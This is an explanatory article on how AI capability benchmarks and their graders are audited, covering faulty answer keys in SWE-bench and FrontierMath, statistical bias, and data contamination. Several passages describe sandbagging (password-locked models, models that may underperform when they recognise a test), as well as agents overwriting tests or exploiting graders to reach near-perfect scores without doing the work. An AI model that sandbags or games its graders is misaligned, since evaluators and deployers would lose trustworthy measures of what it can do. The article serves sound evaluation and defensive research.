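# Validating AI capability evaluations with tasks whose answers are known

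## What a capability score is and how it can be checked

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, compares each response with an answer fixed beforehand, and reports the percentage that are correct. Most systems tested this way today are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text in reply. Many run as agents, meaning that surrounding software lets the model use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many turns before it produces a final result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

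Capability scores feed into decisions about release and safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) names a coding benchmark as one of several tests for whether a model has reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomous action. Underestimates matter too, because a developer who fails to bring out a dangerous ability may release the model that has it, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) warns.

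Agreed methods for checking the scores are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST issued for comment in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software, contains a task about scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user had written a short public report that one of the library's functions accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it. The AI system receives that report and the library's code, and must edit the code to fix the problem.

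To do this, the model relies on a scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold adds instructions to the report, carries the model's commands to a sealed-off computing environment that holds the code, and returns the output so that the model can choose its next step. When the model stops, the evaluator has a record of the run and a set of changed files, and the score depends on the files. Similarly, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

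The next part is the grader, which decides whether a response is correct. Here it is a set of software tests that the system never sees. Some of them failed on the faulty code and passed once the library's own programmers had fixed it. The others passed both before and after the fix, and they catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved if the edited code passes all the tests, and the score is the share of the benchmark's tasks that the system solves.

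On this task, though, the grader almost guarantees a failure. The programmers made the function warn users that the setting was out of use instead of making the setting work, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning. The user's report never mentions a warning, and the programmers settled its wording in a discussion that the model cannot read. A model that repairs the function sensibly therefore gets a zero, which the final percentage counts the same way as a zero caused by a lack of skill.

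Problems in running a test can also affect the score, even when the tasks are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that some companies hosting openly available models returned empty or cut-off answers, which a grader marks as wrong. It also notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in one version of SWE-bench because of infrastructure problems, so their scores came from a slightly different test.

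Several faults in an evaluation can affect the same score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of research papers. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved random processes whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%, 53 points higher. Readers cannot tell from the two scores how much each fault lowered the first one, and Anthropic mentions only corrections that raised its own model's score.

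### Chance error and bias

Chance error in a score has two sources. A model that answers the same question twice may get it right only once, and a different sample of questions on the same subject would have been a little easier or harder. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Running the same tasks again also helps, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that repeated answers average out only the model's own variability and don't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

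Bias pushes the score in one direction and does not shrink as tasks are added. Suppose a system can solve 80% of the tasks in some field, but the benchmark's grading rejects every correct response on one task in ten. The expected score is 72%. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. With 50,000 tasks built the same way, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the expected score is still 8 points too low.

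Attempts to remove chance error from a score can bias it. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, which removes the chance error within each question. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. At the ordinary setting, the model averages two thirds. At zero, it correctly answers every question on which its probability exceeded one half, which is three quarters of all the questions. Its score rises from 67% to 75% without any change in its knowledge.

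Whether a score is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions that could have been included. An evaluator can know the first almost exactly and still be quite unsure of the second. Both differ from the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that skill, and a benchmark can lack it even if every answer in its key is correct. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

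That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kearns adds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

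### What a system can do and what it usually does

A capability is what a system can do when it is set up well and is trying. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French dictionary.

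Elicitation means closing the gap between the two through better prompts, tools, more computation or extra training. The definition above covers only prompts, so it leaves out abilities that a little further training would bring out, which matter if outsiders can obtain the model and train it themselves. Under that definition, a genuine success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

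How a model usually behaves is a separate question from what it can do, and needs separate numbers. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, and on all three about 42% of the time. Someone worried about misuse needs the 98% figure, because it bears on whether the agent can do the task at all, while a company that wants its customers to use the agent needs the 42% figure. Ordinary use also varies in ways a test may not. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

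### Two uses of known answers

An evaluator checks a system against an answer key, which consists of recorded correct answers or software tests that stand in for them. To check the evaluation itself, the evaluator applies the same procedure to known cases and sees whether it gives the right verdict. Known cases are responses, datasets or models whose true status somebody has already established.

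A correct solution is the simplest known case. Anthropic advises writing one for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders, which proves that the task is solvable. An empty response should fail, but sometimes passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of the benchmark's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and an agent should recognise this and refuse. The empty-response agent passed these tasks, scored 38% overall, and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

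A known case can reveal only the faults it triggers. The scikit-learn task would have passed the check with a correct solution, because its hidden tests came from the reference repair itself. To expose the fault, someone who has read only the user's report has to write another correct repair.

An evaluator with a larger collection of responses can measure how well a grader performs. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of a data-analysis agent, separates the grader's verdict from whether the answer matches the key, which human reviewers determined by inspection. It then computes precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts).

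Statistical methods should also be checked against known cases, which researchers can create by simulation. They pick a true score, generate artificial results from it, and see whether the method recovers that score. Keller and colleagues tested their method in a simulation and on results from 22 real models, whose true scores are unknown.

Whole models can also serve as test cases with known answers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the researchers knew the models had the ability, they could measure how much of the performance an elicitation method recovered without the password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) turned the idea into a contest. One team prepared the models, and another, which did not know how they had been trained, had to identify those that were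 sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Researchers plant leaked test questions in the same way. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted benchmark questions at random positions in a model's training text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a model on clean examples and another on a mix of clean examples and six whole benchmarks, repeated three times. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average. However, a method that finds planted cases may still miss an ability or a leak that arose by accident.

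### Where errors come from

| Source of error | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | The instructions omit something that the grader requires, or a response with no skill behind it passes | Either way |
| Grader mistakes | The grader rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form, or accepts a wrong one | Either way |
| Too few tasks | Luck in the questions and answers does not average out | Either way, at random |
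| Run conditions | The scaffold is poor, answers arrive cut off, or earlier runs leave useful files behind | Usually lowers it, sometimes raises it |
| Training leakage | Test questions or answers, exact or reworded, are in the training data | Raises it |
| Test-time leakage | The system reaches the answers during the test | Raises it |
| Adaptation to the test | Developers choose or tune systems by their results on this test | Raises it |
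| Changed behaviour under test | The model holds back, or tries harder than it does in ordinary use | Holding back lowers it; extra effort inflates estimates of usual behaviour |

People who audit a benchmark tend to start with the failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model error, grader error (a correct answer marked wrong) and benchmark error (a defective question or reference solution). Only model error counts against the model. An audit of failures can find faults that lower a score, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct, which can distort the score just as much. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it ran them on too narrow a range of inputs.

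Faults can affect some models more than others, so even a ranking may be wrong. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the instructions were to reach a stated threshold but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Errors can also cancel out. A model that had memorised scikit-learn's code history could pass the broken task described earlier, so the leak would offset the fault in the answer key. The total score might then be about right, but for reasons that would not carry over to new tasks.

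### Why AI systems are harder to test than thermometers or students

One can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, whose temperature is known, and seeing whether it reads zero. The check works equally well however often it is repeated. Students are harder to test because they can memorise past exam papers, but the examiner knows the syllabus, can write a new paper, and can watch the students during the exam.

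Evaluators often do not know what an AI system was trained on, because developers use huge collections of text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect. A published benchmark can get into these collections by many routes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists public tasks, discussions of the issues, reference solutions, hidden tests and leaderboard results among the material that can end up in training data. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that SWE-bench tasks were probably already in the training data of models trained on internet text, since the benchmark draws on public code.

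Developers can run a public benchmark on every version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. An agent with web access can also look things up during the test. Epoch AI notes that in the worst case the agent finds the original dataset, or a site that hosts parts of it, and that evaluators therefore have to keep adding to their lists of blocked sites.

The last difficulty is that a system may recognise a test and act differently during it. Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors, and Greenblatt and colleagues use that case to illustrate how a developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors. They add that a model which understands its situation might underperform of its own accord. Adding more tasks would not expose such a model, since it could underperform on all of them.

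## Building answer keys and auditing them

A model's score depends on the answer key, so the key is the first thing to check. Benchmark builders usually get their keys either by asking experts to write questions and check each other's answers, or by taking tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers have already solved the problem and written tests for it. Audits in 2026 found far more errors in both kinds of benchmark than earlier checks had led people to expect.

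### Questions that experts write

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist writes each question, and a second specialist in the same field tries to answer it and comments on it. The writer revises the question, and a third specialist tries the new version. Three skilled people from outside the field then try to answer it with access to the web. The specialists' answers are evidence of whether the question has a single correct answer, and the outsiders' answers show how well someone without the expertise can do by searching the web.

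*All evaluations*, a list of the tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. But the 65% is the experts' accuracy on the whole GPQA collection before any filtering.

Experts disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time, but in about a quarter of those cases the expert described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%, which leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt. Diamond keeps only the questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake.

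Experts can still agree on a faulty question. One physics question in GPQA uses the term "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these operators describe changes to states rather than the states themselves, and one of its formulas has a wrong coefficient. The first expert agreed with the writer anyway. The second pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed because writers revised their questions only once, after the first expert's comments. A physicist who saw the question later could still work out which option the writer wanted. More rounds of checking would have cost a lot, since each question already took roughly two hours of experts' time at almost $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000 to make.

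More than 60 mathematicians wrote unpublished problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each problem typically takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or mathematical objects such as matrices. A program can check them, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them.

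The two review procedures probably differ in how many errors they can catch. An expert who checks a GPQA question has to answer it without help. When a problem takes days to solve, a reviewer is more likely to read through the writer's solution, and it is easy to miss a mistake in someone else's reasoning.

### Tasks from software history

Software projects can supply answers with less work. A pull request is a set of proposed edits to a shared project, which the people in charge can accept, or "merge". *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported problem, and changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 2,294 tasks, each with a reference solution and a set of hidden tests that nobody had to write for the benchmark.

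As in the scikit-learn task, the programmers wrote those tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions.

The simplest check on an answer key is whether the reference solution passes, and some tasks fail it. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the SWE-bench data to test how well models write software tests, reports that the reference solution for 311 of the 2,294 tasks either would not run without errors or did not pass reliably.

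To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to screen SWE-bench tasks. It first tested them on examples from 50 tasks that its own engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from 0 to 3 on whether the problem report was too vague, and again on whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3%. From the roughly 540 that remained, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

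Acting on the worst of three ratings throws out many good tasks to catch the bad ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. If each developer wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks and misses half of the broken ones, and their mistakes are independent, the three together discard 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³) and let through 12.5% of the broken ones (0.5³). However, people who read the same report and tests tend to overlook the same things, so more broken tasks will survive than this calculation suggests.

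Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) later tried to deal with these faults while building the tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and rewrote the descriptions by hand, adding a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where it mattered, the names of the functions those tests call. They ran each reference solution several times and dropped any task whose tests did not pass every time. Human reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that average 107 lines of code across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept private to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, and 276 come from code that Deng and colleagues bought from start-ups.

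### Three audits in 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

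They judged 82 of these tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. In 49, the tests demand a particular implementation. In 26, the tests check for something the description never asks for. The remaining 7 have other problems.

One of the 49 tasks involves pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of code, ignored "type hints", which programmers use to state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmers who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. If a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams. In a different task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three problems, and the tests check all three even though the task description covers only one.

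The 82 broken tasks OpenAI found are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are lenient enough to accept a wrong solution, or if it remembers the reference solution from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could recite details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI chose the tasks it reviewed because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark.

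OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-bench Pro, but within months it had to audit that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and investigated failures, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, examining the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's results.

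| Result of the review | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault: tests too lenient | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Main fault: strict tests, or missing or misleading instructions | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) |

The last row is the total minus the row above it, assuming that OpenAI counted each task once, under its main fault. If so, the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks are unfair to good work. They disagree mostly about lenient tests, of which the engineers counted more than twice as many as the other review did. Both figures leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

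An auditor outside OpenAI had warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after the company recommended it. The auditor examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was supposed to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The auditor also found a task whose tests require a wrong solution. The project's programmers had made an "is not one of" condition behave like "is one of", and the benchmark took its tests from the version before they noticed the mistake. A random sample includes tasks that models pass, which would explain why lenient tests stood out more than they did in OpenAI's review. Another outsider went through the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, the upper end of which is close to the figure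 in the last row of the table.

The FrontierMath audit was the biggest surprise, because earlier error estimates had been so low. At the 2024 launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the estimate at release as 7%, said Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and used a cautious 10% for its own calculation.

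In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. Human review followed, and the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June 2026, lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

The earlier reviewers seem to have missed most of the errors. Chance in choosing the subsample can't explain the gap between 7% and 42%. If 42% of problems have errors, even a random sample of only 20 has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of including fewer than two of them. Different definitions of an error may explain part of the gap, since the 42% covers every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, while the 7% covered only faults that made a problem unusable. But even counting only fatal errors, the AI-assisted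 review flagged a third of the problems. The hardest problems, which Epoch added later as "Tier 4", don't explain the gap either, because Epoch changed or removed a smaller share of them (19 of 50) than of the others (128 of 300).

Strong models make such errors easier to find, because nobody can see a right answer marked wrong until a model solves the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem, and that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered it correctly.

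### How broken tasks change a score

A short formula shows what these faults do to a score. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy on sound tasks. Suppose that a share *b* of the tasks fails every response, and a share *c* passes every response. The model then gets nothing from the first share, full marks from the second, and a proportion *a* of what remains:

expected score = (1 − b − c) × a + c

With b = 0.25 and c = 0.05, which is close to what OpenAI's two reviews imply for SWE-bench Pro, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has an expected score of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.61, which is 19 percentage points below its true accuracy.

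The size of the error depends on the model. Subtracting *a* from the expected score gives a bias of *c*(1 − *a*) − *ba*, which is zero when *a* = *c*/(*b* + *c*), or about 17% with the same numbers. A model weaker than this gets a score that is too high, because lenient tasks raise its score more than unfair ones lower it, and a stronger model gets a score that is too low. The gap between any two models' scores also shrinks to 70% of its true size. Rankings stay the same if the faults affect all models equally, but the best models' scores bunch together below a ceiling of 1 − *b*, or 75%, and progress seems to stall there.

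The top score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks, which is above that ceiling. If the engineers were right that about 180 tasks grade correct work unfairly, a model that only solved the problems as described could pass just 551. So at least 36 of the successes came from tasks the engineers considered unfair, or at least 26 by the agents' count.

This could happen in several ways. An "unfair" task may still be solvable, because a model that follows a project's naming habits may guess what a hidden test requires. Similarly, someone who knows the field can tell which answer the writer of GPQA's faulty physics question intended. The model may also have seen the reference solution in training. OpenAI found some signs of this on SWE-bench Pro, though fewer than on SWE-bench Verified. Agents sometimes find the solution in the project's files during the test. Or the reviewers may have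 judged some fair tasks unfair.

To allow for this, let *p* be the model's pass rate on the unfair tasks. The expected score becomes (1 − b − c)a + c + bp. Setting it equal to 0.803, with b and c as before, gives 0.70a + 0.25p = 0.753. If the model does as well on unfair tasks as on sound ones, its true accuracy is 79%. If it solves every sound task, it passes about 21% of the unfair ones. So a score of 80.3% is compatible with any true accuracy from 79% to 100%. This range holds only if the audit's figures are correct and the model does no better on unfair tasks than on sound ones. A developer could narrow it a great deal by publishing separate scores for the flagged tasks and the rest.

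The formula assumes that broken tasks would be as difficult as sound ones if they were fixed, which may not be true. When OpenAI replaced SWE-bench with SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's score with the best openly available scaffold rose from 16% to 33.2%. Removing impossible tasks could explain the whole increase if they made up a little over half of the original set. This is plausible, since the developers who reviewed the tasks had flagged more than that. But the new set also has a larger share of easy tasks, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores averaged over several scaffolds still rose, which suggests that removing impossible tasks caused at least part of the gain.

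Lenient tasks are probably rare on FrontierMath, because a model is very unlikely to reach the recorded answer by luck, so the benchmark's errors should mostly lower scores. This fits a summary of Epoch's announcements in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which says the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

The old error estimate also affected what people thought models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once. It estimated that further attempts would raise this to 70% at most, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably beyond the models of the time. If a third of the problems, or about 97, had fatal errors, then errors rather than difficulty could explain most of the 125 that no model had solved.

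### AI models as auditors

FrontierMath provides strong evidence for using AI models to check answer keys. Specialists reviewed every problem before release, and some problems twice, but still missed most of the errors that an AI-assisted review found. Human review also takes a lot of work: the 2024 screening of SWE-bench took about 5,100 separate ratings by developers, and the engineers' review of SWE-bench Pro took at least 1,400. An agent can read the code, run the tests and try alternative solutions for every task, and repeat the process whenever the benchmark changes. OpenAI says many of these faults in benchmarks used to be too expensive to look for at scale.

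A model used to audit an answer key may make the same mistakes as the models under test, and human review of the problems it flags won't catch the errors it misses. Suppose a mathematics problem has a tempting wrong answer. If the key is correct but the auditing model gives that answer, it will report that the key is wrong, and a mathematician who checks the report carefully can dismiss it. If the key itself contains the wrong answer, the auditing model will agree with it and raise no flag. No human then looks at the problem, and every model that makes the same mistake gets a point for it.

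The agents that reviewed SWE-bench Pro found fewer than half as many lenient tests as the engineers did, which is some evidence of this kind of blind spot. Lenient tests are the fault that makes models look better than they are. It's hard to say how much of the gap between the two counts is due to the agents, because the categories were partly a matter of judgement. The agents and engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the tasks that both considered broken. The engineers' count also isn't fully independent, because they saw only tasks that the automated filter had picked out and could consult its analysis after forming a first opinion.

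Scores rise when auditors fix errors that penalise correct answers, even if they miss the errors that credit wrong ones. A higher score after an audit therefore doesn't prove that the audit worked.

Both problems can be addressed with fairly little effort. An organisation can plant known faults in a benchmark, including some lenient tests, and count how many the auditing model finds. It can also have people examine a random sample of the tasks that the model passed as sound. If they check 60 such tasks and find nothing wrong, then probably fewer than 5% of all the tasks the model passed are broken, provided that the reviewers do not miss faults. After FrontierMath, that condition cannot be taken for granted.

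Some mathematicians avoid using an answer key. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, the model has to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. No one needs to know the answer beforehand, and an invalid proof can't pass. Errors can still enter when someone translates the problem statement into Lean. Of the 68 problems, 50 came from an existing Google collection, and AI translated the other 18. Epoch says its staff are not experts in Lean and that errors may exist.

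### What a correct key leaves open

Even if every answer in a key is right, the benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Only about half of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any evidence of construct validity. Roughly half of the 445 tried to test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, which makes it hard to show that they measure it. The review also found that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which were often written for a different purpose and which models are more likely to have seen in training.

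The benchmarks in this section also test only part of the ability they are meant to measure. Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified that require changes to only one or two lines of code, whereas work in industry often involves hundreds of lines in several files. Even with a perfect key, the benchmark would mostly measure small repairs. FrontierMath needs answers that a program can check, so it leaves out problems whose solution is an argument rather than a number. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a sceptical user of these models, argues that competitions with integer answers require rather different skills from other mathematics, and that a high score on FrontierMath is therefore weaker evidence of general mathematical ability than people assume.

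One way to test such claims is to look at many benchmarks together. If a model has a skill, that skill should show up in every test that needs it. Psychologists have long given people a range of tests and used a latent factor model, a statistical method that explains the pattern of scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. In his thesis, Kearns argues that this method goes wrong with language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so it finds one dominant "ability" that is little more than model size.

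Computer scientists have adapted scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, by replacing size with a few summary numbers extracted from the model's benchmark scores. Kearns objects that this method makes no allowance for measurement error, so it treats every quirk in the scores as real. The resulting summary numbers are hard to interpret and fit the chosen benchmarks too closely.

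His own "structured capabilities model" combines the two. Size influences a set of abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with error allowed for in the second step. He fitted all three to public benchmark scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. His model fitted the data better than the psychologists' method on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the approach based on scaling laws.

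Predicting scores on unseen benchmarks is a harder test than most benchmark builders attempt, and it is good evidence that the estimated abilities are more than a summary of the data. But the estimates still come entirely from benchmark scores. Kearns reasons that errors in single benchmarks should matter less when there are many benchmarks. This is true of errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but if most of the tests use short questions with easily graded answers, or if their questions leaked into the same training data, the estimated ability will include the effect of that shared feature. Checking whether a score on mathematics tests predicts useful mathematical work requires comparing the score with performance on that work.

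## Testing graders and test environments with known cases

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still produce wrong scores, because the grader may misapply the key or the test environment may be faulty. Evaluators can use known cases to find many of these faults before testing any model.

### Four submissions and what they reveal

The reference solution should pass. If it fails, the task is impossible as it stands, perhaps because some software is missing or the tests don't match the solution. Evaluators need to repeat this check from time to time, because a task can break after release. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, relies partly on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its section on the Chrome browser, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. *AI Agent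 Benchmarks are Broken*, an article on the same research, describes a case where the grader looked for a label that the site had removed from its page's code, so correct actions failed.

A grader should fail empty or irrelevant submissions. An agent that gave empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks because, on the impossible tasks, the grader checks only that the agent changed nothing. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader searches the response for a passage from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes.

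A grader should pass correct solutions that differ from the reference solution. If it fails them, it is checking for resemblance to the reference, as some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench do. For short answers, an evaluator can generate variants such as 0.5, 1/2 and 50% automatically. For longer tasks, people have to write the alternatives. If a task involves changing something, such as a flight booking, the answer key has to list every final state that counts as success.

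A grader should reject solutions that are nearly right but still wrong. Suppose a program is meant to replace the negative numbers in a list with zero and leave the rest alone. If the test lists contain only negative numbers, a program that always returns zeros will pass. Submitting that program would expose the gap in the tests, while an empty submission would not. Evaluators can create nearly right solutions by introducing a single mistake into a correct one.

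Even a few lenient tests can distort a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect repairs, and that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues collected checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on earlier reports of faults and on 17 benchmarks that major AI developers use or that had won academic awards. One part of the checklist covers task validity, which means that a system can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Another covers outcome validity, which means that a passing grade indicates success. The rest covers reporting, including whether the benchmark's developers publish simple baselines and admit known weaknesses.

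They then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven in the grading, and all ten fell short on reporting. The faults affected scores by very different amounts. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, they inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing any jobs. Estimating how far each score is off is therefore more useful than counting faulty benchmarks.

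The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut. Looking for such patterns helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. Agents passed one type of attack so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach a server directly when only a successful attack should have reached it. The benchmark also counted another type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

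### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley went further than the empty submission and built an agent to get the highest score it could without doing the work. The agent scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of eight well-known agent benchmarks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

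A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the evaluator also knows how the system got it. The audit doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because an agent built to find shortcuts may use ones that ordinary agents never try. Determining whether the scores are inflated requires records of real runs.

The researchers blame poor isolation between the agent and the grader. A safer design runs the grader in a separate, clean environment that the agent can't alter, and keeps the answers where the agent can't access them. The grader also shouldn't rely on any report of success from a program that the agent could have changed.

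Members of the same team later automated the search for such faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for weaknesses in a benchmark and proves them by using them to obtain a score. The tool may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

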